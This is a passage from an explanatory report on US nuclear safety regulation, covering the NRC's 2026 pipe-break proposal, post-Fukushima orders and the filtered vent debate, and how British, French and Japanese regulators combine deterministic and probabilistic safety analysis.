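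Going much higher creates a licensing problem. Since 1973 regulators have interpreted the requirement for a coolable core to mean that pellets must stay inside the cladding and rods must stay in their bundles. In 2022 the commissioners told staff to address escaping fuel in a new rule on higher enrichment. In 2024 they asked staff to consider the abandoned break-size rule at the same time. That rule reappeared in July 2026 in the NRC's large package of licensing reforms.

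The two are connected mostly through calculation. Less pessimistic assumptions for the largest breaks lower the calculated cladding temperature, so fewer rods burst in the calculation and little or no fuel escapes. The NRC describes this as "analytically resolving" the issue. The fuel would behave no differently in a real guillotine break under bad conditions. The argument is that such a combination is too unlikely to govern the design, so approval of the new fuel would depend heavily on the estimated frequency of pipe breaks.

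The Union of Concerned Scientists and two members of the public opposed any approach that allows fuel to escape, and another commenter wanted the NRC to wait for more research. The agency has not ruled out that an owner could show some escaped fuel to be harmless, but nobody has yet defined how much would be acceptable. It chose this approach partly because the 2010 draft would save time. Companies had stressed the schedule in their comments.

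Ralph Meyer's petition against the temperature and oxidation limits included his deterministic alternative, which would have limited burst rods to 1 percent of the rods after a small break and 10 percent after a large one. This would have addressed escaping fuel directly, but Meyer acknowledged that the percentages were engineering judgments. The NRC rejected the petition in *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) because it preferred a risk-informed approach.

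The 2026 proposal also contains a stricter requirement. The research behind the NRC's 2014 proposal on brittle cladding showed that hydrogen absorbed during normal use speeds up embrittlement, so the present limits may not always keep the cladding ductile. Only owners who adopt the relaxed rules in section 50.46a would have to account for this. Other owners could keep the old limits unless the NRC later decides to extend the requirement to them, and the NRC would check their plants' safety every year.

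### What the 2026 proposal would change

Under the proposal, the owner would analyze breaks in two groups:

| | Breaks up to the transition size | Larger breaks, up to the guillotine break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Design-basis accident | Beyond-design-basis accident |
| Additional failure | The worst single failure | None |
| Grid power | Lost | May be available |
| Equipment that counts | Safety-related only | Other equipment too |
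| Calculation | Conservative model, or a realistic one with 95 percent probability of meeting the limits | Realistic model with no allowance for uncertainty |

The owner must still show that the core stays coolable after the largest break. But a realistic calculation without an uncertainty allowance gives a middle estimate, and the actual temperature could easily be higher.

Backup power for the equipment that copes with larger breaks could depend on operators acting manually within about 30 minutes. If the grid failed when the pipe broke, that would probably be too late to save the fuel, because the vessel empties in well under a minute. The NRC presents the requirement as a precaution for managing a severe accident.

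Owners could use the new margin to raise power, burn fuel longer, start diesel generators more slowly or remove some water tanks. The NRC expects some changes to improve safety, because owners could adjust equipment to better handle small breaks, which are more likely. Other changes, especially power increases, could add risk. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, on the wider package's aim of "expanding the capacity of existing reactors".

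The proposal keeps the 2007 limit. All the changes an owner makes under the rule may together add no more than 10⁻⁶ a year to the CDF and 10⁻⁷ a year to the large early release frequency (LERF). This cap on the total is stricter than Regulatory Guide 1.174. But with the NRC's approval, an owner may offset an increase with unrelated improvements to the plant, so the limit applies to the net increase.

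An owner with an approved evaluation process could also make changes without asking the NRC first, if each adds less than 10⁻⁷ to CDF and less than 10⁻⁸ to LERF. The NRC acknowledges that enough of these changes could together exceed the overall limit. It expects most to add far less risk than the thresholds allow and would rely on periodic reports to notice if they did not.

Owners would also have to inspect a sample of welds in the pipes above the transition size, once before adopting the rule and again in every inspection interval. The experts assumed traditional inspections, about once every ten years, when they estimated the break frequency. Some of the risk-informed inspection programs that owners have adopted since then might include none of the resistant welds in the largest pipes. The NRC does not know how much the break frequency would rise with longer intervals between inspections.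 Without this requirement, owners could cite a low break frequency to justify stopping the inspections that the experts assumed would continue.

### Checking a twenty-year-old estimate

Before reviving the rule, the NRC checked whether the old frequency estimates were still valid. It first looked for accidents the original studies had missed or underestimated, and found several that could open a hole larger than the transition size, including a failed shutdown that bursts several weakened pipes, a dropped crane load and badly tightened bolts on an access cover. It then made three comparisons.

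Engineers used a newer computer model of crack growth to simulate up to 80 years of operation for four of the pipes that the original panel had used as test cases. The estimated frequencies were similar to the original ones or lower, but the engineers mostly reused the original assumptions and inputs, so any error in those would have carried over.

The NRC also questioned its own specialists and two members of the original panel. The two panelists said the old estimates were still conservative, and neither group found a general problem that would undermine the transition size. The panelists' view is weak independent evidence because they had helped to make the estimates. The interviews were more useful for identifying subjects the rule should cover, such as corrosion cracking in the main pipes and failures of the structures that support them.

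Operating experience is the best of the three checks. Analysts compared records from 1970 to 2004 with those since 2005 and found that the estimated frequency of large breaks had fallen at both types of reactor. The only pipes that had ruptured in the coolant boundary were a few less than 2 inches across. But no large pipe has broken, so the analysts had to use a model to estimate how often cracks and leaks would lead to a large break.

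Starting in late 2021, the French utility EDF found corrosion cracks in stainless steel pipes connected to the main coolant loops of several reactors. The pipes had not failed, which supports the case that inspection works. In American plants, breaks in such attached pipes would stay in the design basis, because they are no larger than the transition size.

### Earthquakes at particular plants

The NRC could not settle the effect of earthquakes for all plants at once. The updated calculations still put the chance of an earthquake breaking undamaged main pipes well below 10⁻⁵ a year, but cracked pipes are a harder case. The NRC had calculated in 2008 that a rare earthquake would break a cracked main pipe only if the crack extended about 30 percent of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the pipe. No one has found a crack that large in the main loop of a pressurized-water reactor,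 but the calculations covered 26 plants and did not represent the worst conditions at every plant.

An earthquake can also break a pipe indirectly, by toppling or shifting the heavy equipment connected to it. The NRC studied this at two plants and estimated a frequency of about 10⁻⁶ a year. The industry's Electric Power Research Institute studied three and estimated up to 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is 60% of the 10⁻⁵ cutoff before counting any other cause. After Fukushima, plant owners had to reassess their earthquake hazards, and the estimates changed noticeably at some sites.

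The NRC argues that an earthquake strong enough to break the main pipes would probably also disable several trains of the cooling equipment, so designing that equipment for a bigger break would not help much. That is a good reason not to raise the transition size for every plant. But large breaks may not be rare at a particular site, so the proposal would require each owner to assess its own plant using the latest hazard estimates.

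The transition size would not automatically apply to plants licensed after 2015, because neither the original study nor the recheck covered newer designs. Owners of those plants would have to propose a transition size and show that larger breaks happen less than once in 100,000 years.

### Ruling out breaks by location

In November 2025 the NRC published draft guidance on a separate way to relax the same requirement. According to PRIA's *NRC Downgrades Some Nuke Leaks to 'Worse Than Planned' Status* (2025), a summary of the notice, staff could decide that an applicant need not assume a design-basis break at every conceivable location. They could take account of design features such as a reactor vessel that has few openings, holds a lot of water above the core or cools itself without pumps. Unlike the transition size, which is based on how big a break is, this relaxation would be based on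 where the break happens and how the plant would respond.

Weaver and colleagues welcome the direction but object to deciding exemptions one plant at a time. They argue that the evidence on pipe breaks is the same for all plants and justifies a general rule. They also argue that the extra safeguards in the draft do not match the risk. Their case is strongest for cracks in the main pipes, because materials and inspection programs are similar across the fleet. It is weaker for earthquakes and new designs, the two areas where the NRC's recheck could not support a general answer.

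In July 2026, when Section 50.46a was still a proposal, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards commented on the whole package and warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety weaknesses. The committee had given its advice on the higher-enrichment rule in February 2025, more than a year before the NRC published the proposal, and did not review the fuel and pipe-break provisions again.

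## What did the NRC add, and decline to change, after Fukushima?

The proposed pipe-break rule would remove an accident from the design basis because engineers estimate that it is very rare. By contrast, the design basis for Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was too lenient. It included a tsunami, but one far smaller than the wave that hit the plant on March 11, 2011.

The earthquake that caused the tsunami cut the plant's grid connection. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started at all six units, much as designed. About 40 minutes later, a wave more than 14 meters high hit the site, about 8 meters above what it could withstand. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived, and the crew used it to keep Units 5 and 6 safe.

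Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011), in *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*, estimated that the Fukushima reactors that had been running lost cooling after several hours (Unit 1), about 36 hours (Unit 3) and about 71 hours (Unit 2). The American blackout rule required only 8 hours of the most exposed plants. Even 71 hours, about nine times as long, wasn't enough at Fukushima, partly because the devastation around the site delayed outside help.

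The single-failure criterion gave little protection because one wave disabled nearly all the redundant equipment. Flooding can also have what Miller and colleagues call a "cliff-edge" effect, in which a small rise in the water sharply increases the consequences. A 6-meter sea wall may protect completely against a 5.9-meter wave and almost not at all against a 6.5-meter one, so an error in the estimated wave height matters much more than an equal error in, say, the strength of a pipe with a wide safety margin.

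### A patchwork

Miller led the Near-Term Task Force, a group of senior NRC staff that the commissioners set up within weeks of the accident and gave 90 days. It concluded that a similar sequence was unlikely in the United States and that running plants posed no imminent risk. It also found that American protection against such events had grown piece by piece into a "patchwork" with three levels:

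- Design-basis requirements, with strict quality rules and regular inspection.
- Requirements for a few beyond-design-basis events, such as station blackout and failed shutdowns, with looser quality rules and less inspection.
- Voluntary industry programs, including the guidelines that tell a crew what to do once the core is melting. Inspectors paid these little attention because they had no requirement to inspect against.

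The flood rules were uneven too. Some plants relied heavily on sandbags, temporary walls and portable equipment. Units on the same site could have different design-basis floods because the NRC had licensed them at different times. Plants on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts had no tsunami analysis in their licensing bases. The NRC had never systematically updated the design basis of older plants as knowledge of earthquakes and floods improved.

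The first of the task force's 12 recommendations was a new framework that would balance defense in depth with risk estimates. The existing design-basis rules would stay mostly unchanged. A new category of "extended design-basis" requirements would include the existing rules on blackout and failed shutdowns, plus any new ones, and would have its own quality standards. PRA would help decide which category each event belonged in, based on its likely frequency. The new category could also include events that the NRC moved out of the design basis, and the task force named the largest pipe breaks as a candidate.

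The task force also wanted the NRC to treat its proposals as part of adequate protection, which would exempt them from the backfit rule's cost test. The NRC had set a precedent after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it required every plant, as a matter of adequate protection, to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion.

### Portable pumps and spare power

The commissioners set the framework aside for separate study and moved faster on equipment. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders. One required boiling-water reactors with early General Electric containments to have reliable vents, and another required instruments that show the water level in used-fuel pools.

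The third order, the broadest, required every owner to prepare for all the reactors on a site losing all alternating current and their normal means of removing heat at the same time. The crew would first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally equipment brought in from elsewhere. The order set no time limit like the blackout rule's 4 or 8 hours.

This requirement is almost purely deterministic. The owner must assume that the power is lost, whatever the cause and however unlikely. The NRC imposed the requirement as adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefit exceeded the cost. The requirement also partly addresses the accidents that PRAs leave out, because a portable pump can help in an accident that no analyst has listed, if the crew can reach and connect it.

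The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the orders on portable equipment and fuel-pool instruments into a permanent rule, section 50.155. The guidelines for a melting core stayed voluntary. The task force had criticized that arrangement, and staff had wanted to make the guidelines mandatory, but in 2015 the commissioners removed the requirement from the proposed rule because a majority did not think it passed the backfit test.

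### Which flood must the pumps survive?

In 2012 the NRC had also asked owners to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with current methods, and at some sites the new figures were higher than the design basis. The staff's draft of the final rule would have required owners to account for them in their plans for portable equipment.

On January 24, 2019, the commissioners voted 3–2 to approve the rule without that requirement, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. Section 50.155, now in force (eCFR, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*), requires reasonable protection for the portable equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis.

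Suppose a plant's design-basis flood is 5 meters and the new estimate is 7. An owner who stores the emergency pumps at 6 meters complies with the rule, but the flood most likely to make the pumps necessary would also submerge them. The emergency pumps would then have the same weakness that Fukushima exposed in installed safety equipment.

The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, held that the NRC should deal with the new hazards plant by plant. The NRC was already doing this in a review that began in 2012, and it could order changes wherever it found them necessary. They thought nobody had shown that a general requirement was needed for adequate protection. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran argued that the decision let plants prepare for hazards calculated decades earlier with much weaker science, instead of the ones they actually faced.

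The majority had a point about variety, since the new figures changed little at many sites. But the plant-by-plant approach depends on the NRC following through each time, and the NRC must repeat the process for any later increase in the estimates. The task force had expected earthquake estimates to keep changing and wanted owners to re-evaluate them at regular intervals.

### Filters on the vents

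The order on vents led to the clearest test of whether defense in depth could justify a requirement that the numbers did not.

Mark I and Mark II containments, the early General Electric designs, are small and rely on a pool of water to condense steam. If the pool overheats, pressure builds, and the crew may have to vent the containment to keep it from failing. Venting after the fuel has melted releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent line would trap much of it.

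In November 2012 NRC staff gave the commissioners four options:

1. Keep the 2012 order as it was.
2. Require vents that would still work after the core had melted.
3. Require those vents to have filters.
4. Set a performance standard for keeping radioactive material in, and let each owner choose how to meet it.

NRC staff recommended the third option, filtered vents. The requirement would have covered 23 Mark I and 8 Mark II reactors, according to *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013), a release by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear published on Common Dreams. Power Magazine reported an NRC estimate of up to $15 million per vent and outside estimates of $30 million or more. For 31 reactors, the total would be up to $465 million by the NRC's estimate and $930 million or more by the outside estimates.

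The quantified benefits did not cover the cost, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose core damage that would require venting happens 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year and the reactor has 25 years left. The chance that the filter is ever needed is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000. To break even, a $15 million filter would have to prevent this much harm per accident:

$15 million ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁴) = $30 billion

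Few estimates of the harm from one release would reach that figure. But if the frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, Kaiser's estimate from counting the world's accidents, the filter has to prevent only $3 billion of harm per release. Discounting future benefits would raise both figures. So whether the filter is worth its cost depends heavily on whether one trusts the PRAs or the accident record.

Staff argued that quantified and unquantified factors together made filters a cost-justified, substantial improvement. They did not rest their case on the higher frequency, and argued that the numbers left out too much. The containments were known to be vulnerable after a core melt, and nobody could predict well how such an accident would develop. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* also quotes the staff as saying that filters offered "the most regulatory certainty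 and the timeliest implementation".

The ACRS agreed with half of this. According to the NRC staff's reply, the committee found that risk-informed cost-benefit analysis did not justify more measures, but that the NRC should still consider additional defense in depth to make up for the uncertainties. Like the industry, it preferred the performance standard. *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (2012), on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, reports that staff thought this approach would work but take too long.

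There was also an engineering argument against starting with filters. In a Mark I containment, molten fuel that spreads across the floor can melt through the steel wall, letting radioactive material bypass the vent and its filter. Water on the floor makes this less likely and traps some of the radioactive material. The suppression pool also removes much of the radioactive material from steam vented through it. A filter therefore adds less protection than it first appears to, unless the crew can also get water into the containment.

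In light of Fukushima, the strongest argument for filters seems to be that they give crews less reason to delay venting. Doug True, an engineering consultant quoted by Power Magazine, partly blamed the hydrogen explosions there on delays in deciding to open the vents. Cost-benefit models account poorly for this hesitation.

On March 19, 2013 the commissioners chose the second option. They ordered vents that would work after a core melt and left filters to a rulemaking, in which staff would have to develop a technical basis and compare filters with other strategies. They also told staff to seek their guidance on how far an analysis could rely on unquantified benefits. Beyond Nuclear (2014) accused the agency of ignoring independent experts to protect a struggling industry. The June 2013 order did reflect the engineering argument, since owners could satisfy its second phase by providing a reliable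 way to add water to the containment.

In August 2015 the commissioners ended the rulemaking. Staff had estimated that the cancer risk near these plants was already far below the NRC's safety goal, which left little for a filter to improve. But the safety goals don't cover contaminated land or lost homes, which made up much of the harm at Fukushima. Allison Macfarlane, the NRC's chairman from 2012 to 2014, had argued that the agency should consider the financial, ecological and social damage an accident could do, as well as radiation doses.

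### The framework nobody wanted enough

Two groups inside the NRC had meanwhile proposed a more orderly way to make such decisions. One was the Near-Term Task Force. The other, led by George Apostolakis, then a commissioner, had started work before the accident. Its report, *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (NUREG-2150; Apostolakis, Lui and colleagues, 2012), recommended using rulemaking to create a "design-enhancement" category for beyond-design-basis accidents. Under the version that staff later evaluated, every plant would need a PRA that met NRC criteria, and owners would use it to look for weaknesses that general rules had missed. They could also use it to support relaxing some design-basis requirements.

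Staff answered both groups with a smaller plan. Satorius (2013), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, the paper known as SECY-13-0132, proposed three things:

- A "design-basis extension" category, which staff would create through internal guidance and apply only to future requirements.
- A policy statement defining defense in depth, with criteria for deciding how much is enough. Staff gave filtered vents as an example of a decision that needed such criteria.
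- Closer checks on voluntary industry programs.

The plan did not require PRAs. Staff doubted that searching each plant for its own weaknesses would pass the backfit test, and described their proposals as modest improvements not needed to keep reactors safe.

That candor helped defeat the plan. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) shows that only William Ostendorff wanted to go ahead with the first two proposals as written. He pointed out that staff had struggled to decide what quality standards the new portable equipment should meet, the kind of question a standard category would have answered.

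Svinicki opposed all three. She reasoned that if the changes weren't needed for safety, they would divert people from work that was. She thought staff had underestimated the cost, and she objected to their creating a basis for new requirements without a formal rulemaking. She also valued having no fixed definition of defense in depth, because that left the NRC flexible.

Apostolakis rejected the new category for nearly the opposite reason. He thought it would do little about the patchwork without guidance on which events belonged in it and plant-specific PRAs to find them. He cited Garrick's studies at Indian Point, where two sister units had different levels of risk from different causes. William Magwood found the category "pointless, extraneous, and confusing", since the portable equipment was meant for a broad range of events rather than a defined set. Macfarlane saw merit in the first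 two proposals but wanted to make them part of the longer-term work on NUREG-2150. Apostolakis and Magwood wanted the same for the defense-in-depth proposal.

In May 2014 the commissioners closed the task force's first recommendation and told staff to reconsider the two proposals as part of that longer-term work. All five commissioners except Svinicki had supported at least a review of how well plants were carrying out the most important voluntary programs.

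The longer-term work did not produce a new framework either. McCree (2015), in *Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation of a Risk Management Regulatory Framework*, advised the commissioners to keep the existing framework and improve it step by step. Plant owners did not want to pay for PRAs of the necessary quality. Staff also considered a voluntary version, in which owners with good PRAs could adopt a different licensing basis if they fixed the weaknesses they found. The ACRS supported this version, but few others did.

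All three members of the public who commented on defense in depth supported writing criteria for it. Staff estimated that this would take 6.3 person-years spread over three to four years, and decided that the uncertain benefit didn't justify the work when budgets were tight. Mary Drouin, who led the historical review of defense in depth, refused to endorse the paper and estimated the work at 1.0 to 1.5 person-years for the whole agency. The NRC's lawyers also thought staff might be overstating the difficulty, and expected criteria to make decisions faster, more consistent, and easier to defend in court.

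NRC staff agreed that criteria for defense in depth might be useful but advised against them. They offered instead to clarify the seven defense-in-depth considerations already in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which applies to changes that plant owners propose. When the NRC itself has to justify the added protection from a new requirement, as with the filters, there is still no agreed measure of how much defense in depth is enough.

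## How do other countries combine the two approaches?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards for national regulators to adopt, already had a category for beyond-design-basis accidents when the NRC commissioners dropped the proposed U.S. one in 2014. Britain, France and Japan all start from deterministic analysis, as the United States does, and none of them lets a PRA replace it. They differ in how much else an owner must analyze and in what can lead to mandatory improvements at an existing plant.

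| | Role of PRA | Numerical risk goals | What can force an improvement on an existing plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Optional for most decisions at operating plants | Policy, not law | Adequate protection, or a substantial gain that justifies its cost |
| United Kingdom | Expected for every power reactor | Guidance for inspectors | A legal duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable |
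| France | Complements the deterministic case | Guidance | A review every ten years against modern designs |
| Japan | Owners report results to the regulator | Interim | New technical standards, with no cost test |

### Britain puts numbers on the design basis

In Britain the owner writes a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is safe, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it against a published set of principles. Under the edition that ONR was preparing to replace in late 2026 (ONR, 2014), a power reactor's safety case should include a deterministic analysis of design-basis accidents, a PRA and an analysis of severe accidents.

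Frequency estimates determine which events the deterministic analysis covers. An owner may leave out faults inside the plant that are expected less than about once in 100,000 years, and natural hazards conservatively estimated to occur less than once in 10,000 years. The American criterion for natural hazards uses the worst event on record plus a margin, and does not specify a frequency.

A fault's frequency also determines the largest radiation dose inspectors will tolerate. For someone off the site, the upper level is 1 millisievert (mSv) if the fault is expected more often than once in 1,000 years, 10 mSv if it is expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 mSv if it is expected between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. The American rules sort accidents in a similar way, but without stated frequencies.

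The British cutoff for faults inside the plant is 10⁻⁵ a year, the same figure the NRC used to set the transition break size. An owner who leaves out a rarer fault must still show by other means, such as the PRA, that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

The British deterministic test is stricter than the American one in two ways. First, the owner must assume that the worst single failure happens while the worst combination of equipment that the plant's rules allow is out for maintenance. A plant with two emergency generators could not pass if its rules allowed one to be out while the reactor ran, because the other would be the assumed failure. The NRC instead suspends the single-failure criterion during such outages and limits how long they last. Second, the owner must show that the plant has no "cliff edge", where a slightly worse event would have much worse consequences. The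 NRC's task force found this problem in American flood protection.

### Targets that do not bind, and a duty that does

ONR sets its numerical targets at two levels. Risks above the Basic Safety Level are generally unacceptable for a new plant. Below the Basic Safety Objective, inspectors need not press for improvements. Two of the targets for accidents are:

| Per year | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
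| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of death for a person off the site | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The second target limits the total number of deaths, which the American safety goals do not.

Suppose a plant has the median American CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a tenth of core-damage accidents cause a large early release that eventually kills 100 people. Its LERF is 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the American benchmark. It is also half the upper level of the British target but 50 times the lower level, so British inspectors would still ask what else the owner could do.

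According to ONR, most of the British targets are not mandatory, and the only two that are legal limits concern routine radiation doses. An older plant that exceeds the upper level may keep running if the owner shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk later. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates how firm the levels are when it calls the British hierarchy legally binding and says that a plant above the upper level must stop operating. ONR also warns inspectors not to be drawn into arguments over refining a calculation until it just meets a target, because that "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

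Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 imposes a binding duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. An owner may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the higher the risk, the greater the disproportion must be. The duty still applies to risks below the lower level.

On the earlier figures, a proposed filter on an American containment vent had to prevent $30 billion of harm per accident to break even. If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, a British owner could refuse the same filter only if it would prevent less than $3 billion per accident. The British owner also has to justify leaving a measure out, whereas in the United States the NRC has to justify a backfit. The owner cannot rely on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to undercut established good practice.

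### The 2026 British revision

In July 2026 ONR (2026) opened a consultation on new principles that would change the lower level, and it intended to publish them by the end of the year. The numerical targets would become "risk indicators", and the Basic Safety Objective would become a "regulatory focus level". The guidance that inspectors "need not" seek improvements below that level would change to "should not". ONR would raise the level for the dose to someone off the site after a design-basis accident from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv, and for someone on the site from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. The accident frequencies, including those in the table above, would stay the same.

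Owners would still have the legal duty below the focus level, but ONR would no longer press them on it, so compliance would depend mostly on the owners. The change fits a 2026 policy paper in which the UK government announced a statutory objective for ONR to further growth, climate and national security goals, and promised to apply standards proportionately, "including in relation to cost". ONR expects to revise the framework again after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

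ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is firmer on severe accidents. Under the draft, owners should not exclude a severe accident from the analysis solely because it is infrequent. The draft also lets the deterministic analysis become gradually less conservative as an accident's frequency falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ a year, whereas the NRC's pipe-break proposal would relax the assumptions all at once, at the transition size. A gradual change seems better suited to frequencies that are uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

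### Design extension conditions

The IAEA's design standard, SSR-2/1, calls the category that the NRC turned down "design extension conditions". These are accidents that the designer must provide for even though they are more severe than the design-basis accidents or involve more failures. The designer may analyze them with realistic assumptions instead of conservative ones. The standard divides them into accidents that leave the fuel largely intact and those that melt the core. The IAEA cannot impose the standard, so each national regulator decides how far to adopt it.

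*Design of pressurised water reactors* (2017), a guide from the French regulator ASN, divides design extension conditions into two groups, DEC-A and DEC-B, each with its own acceptance criteria and analysis rules. The American rules on station blackout and failed shutdowns cover DEC-A accidents one at a time. The NRC has no general counterpart to the DEC-B rules for operating plants.

In 2011 the IAEA also published INSAG-25, a report on how to reach decisions. It lists what a regulator or owner should weigh together: standards and good practice, operating experience, deterministic and probabilistic analysis, the organization that runs the plant, and security. The process is close to that of Regulatory Guide 1.174, but it makes organizational weakness a separate factor. It assigns no weights, so two regulators could follow it faithfully and still disagree, as NRC staff disagreed over the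 broken generators at Cook and Palo Verde.

### "Practically eliminated"

A few kinds of accident would release a great deal of radioactive material before anyone could evacuate, so providing for them makes little sense. French and German experts wanted these accidents "practically eliminated" in the EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor designed in the 1990s. IRSN, then the French regulator's technical adviser, gives as examples a large and rapid surge in the chain reaction, explosions, and accidents that bypass the containment (IRSN, 2020).

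The containment may not help in these accidents, so the designer has to show one of two things about each:

- it is physically impossible; or
- specific design measures make it extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence.

For a hydrogen explosion, the designer might install devices that consume the gas as it forms and show that the gas cannot build up to a level that would break the containment. The designer would also have to show that the devices keep working in the heat and steam of a core melt.

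France's IRSN holds that regulators can only judge case by case whether an accident has been practically eliminated, based on deterministic considerations with a PRA as a complement. The UK's ONR holds that meeting a probabilistic criterion is not enough by itself to establish this. An applicant therefore could not leave out the containment just because the reactor's estimated core damage frequency was low.

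But "extremely unlikely" is still a claim about probability, and the test doesn't specify a frequency or define "a high degree of confidence". An applicant could be unsure when it had done enough, just as Westinghouse was with the AP600's containment spray. The test does narrow the argument between the regulator and the designer to a short list of named accidents, instead of defense in depth in general.

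PRA played a secondary role in the design of the EPR. The designers used it from early in the project to find weak points, and French and German guidelines for the reactor called for a much lower core-melt frequency than at existing plants. The plant's protection comes from equipment, including a compartment under the reactor where molten fuel would spread out and cool.

### Old plants and new standards

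Design extension conditions help most with new reactors. For old ones, the regulator's ability to raise the standard after licensing the plant matters more.

French law requires a full safety review of each reactor every ten years. According to Zheng and colleagues, the owner first shows that the plant meets its existing requirements, then compares it with the requirements for the newest designs. The regulator can make further improvements a condition of continued operation. In the recent reviews of the 900-megawatt reactors, the oldest in the fleet, the target was to approach the EPR's ability to contain a core melt. The owner had to add ways to flood molten fuel with water and stabilize it inside the containment.

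The American backfit rule does the opposite, starting from the existing licensing basis and requiring a separate justification for each addition. The French method may also be easier to apply in France, where one company, EDF, owns all the reactors and built them in standard series, so it can spread the cost of designing an upgrade over many units. American plants have many owners, and few share the same design.

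Japan made the largest single change. Its new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), began work in September 2012 and rewrote the safety guidelines. The new requirements took effect on July 8, 2013, according to NRA's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013). They require both portable and permanently installed equipment for severe accidents. They also provide for a "specialized safety facility", which NRA defines as one that limits large radioactive releases if terrorism, such as a deliberate airplane crash, damages the core and the containment fails.

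The NRA also gained the authority to order changes at any plant that no longer meets updated technical standards, without a cost-benefit test. It used this authority after new evidence suggested that an eruption of the Mount Daisen volcano could drop more ash than some plants were designed for, enough to threaten their emergency power supplies. Owners, including Kansai Electric, had to revise their designs. In 2019, the NRC's commissioners voted down a similar general obligation to keep up with new hazard estimates.

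According to Zheng and colleagues, this approach produces little more than compliance. Owners must periodically assess how they could improve safety, but the NRA only comments on these assessments and does not approve them or rigorously check the PRAs they contain.

### Japan's unfinished safety goals

Japan has had draft safety goals since 2003. The interim versions limit a person's risk of death from acute radiation exposure or cancer to 10⁻⁶ a year. After Fukushima, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority added an interim goal that releases of more than 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137 should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years. This amount is roughly a hundredth of the cesium-137 that Fukushima Daiichi released into the air. Cesium-137 is the main reason land stays uninhabitable after an accident, so this goal covers land contamination, which the American goals omit. As of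 mid-2026, an expert committee was still discussing whether to adopt formal goals.

Zheng and colleagues, several of whom work or worked for Japan's atomic energy agency, are wary of adding the usual CDF benchmark of 10⁻⁴. Japanese owners already report CDFs between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, so the benchmark would require no improvement and might revive the complacency that preceded Fukushima. The American limits on changes would be even looser. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a change that raised a plant's CDF tenfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, would still count as small.

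They think a stricter benchmark of 10⁻⁶ would be worse, because owners would adjust their models to meet it. They propose that each owner set its own target below its current estimate, commit to physical improvements that will reach it, and repeat this with a new estimate every ten years. This avoids a benchmark that has no effect, but it gives owners a reason to start with a high estimate. The NRA would have to check that estimate carefully, and it currently lacks the staff and mandate to do so.

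The reported figures warrant caution. Some of the Japanese estimates for earthquakes and tsunamis are as low as 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or one core-damage accident in 10 billion years, yet one tsunami has already caused three core meltdowns in Japan.

### Is there evidence that it made a difference?

French owners' reviews and the Japanese orders led to hardware and design changes at existing plants that the United States either left voluntary or subjected to a cost test. But the difference in equipment is smaller than the difference in rules suggests, because the NRC ordered portable pumps and better vents after Fukushima.

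The accident record is too short to show whether these approaches have made reactors safer. Suppose the French reviews halved the CDF of the country's 57 reactors, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of 20 years without a core-damage accident would rise from about 94 percent to 97 percent, so an accident-free record would be likely with or without the reviews. Comparing PRA results between countries does not settle the question either, because regulators check them to different standards. The low Japanese figures may reflect the 2013 equipment, optimistic modeling or both.

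## Has risk-informed regulation worked as deregulation?

French and Japanese regulators have made owners add equipment to plants that were already running. Critics of the NRC argue that in the United States, risk estimates have mostly served to remove requirements, and that the estimates were not good enough for that use.

The NRC's decisions largely support the claim that risk assessment has mostly been used to remove requirements. Its staff have approved nearly 200 transitions to programs that let plant owners use a PRA to relax a requirement. The main rules the agency adopted because of risk estimates, on failed shutdowns and station blackout, date from the 1980s. After Fukushima, it ordered portable pumps on deterministic grounds, and low risk estimates were part of the reason it did not require filtered vents.

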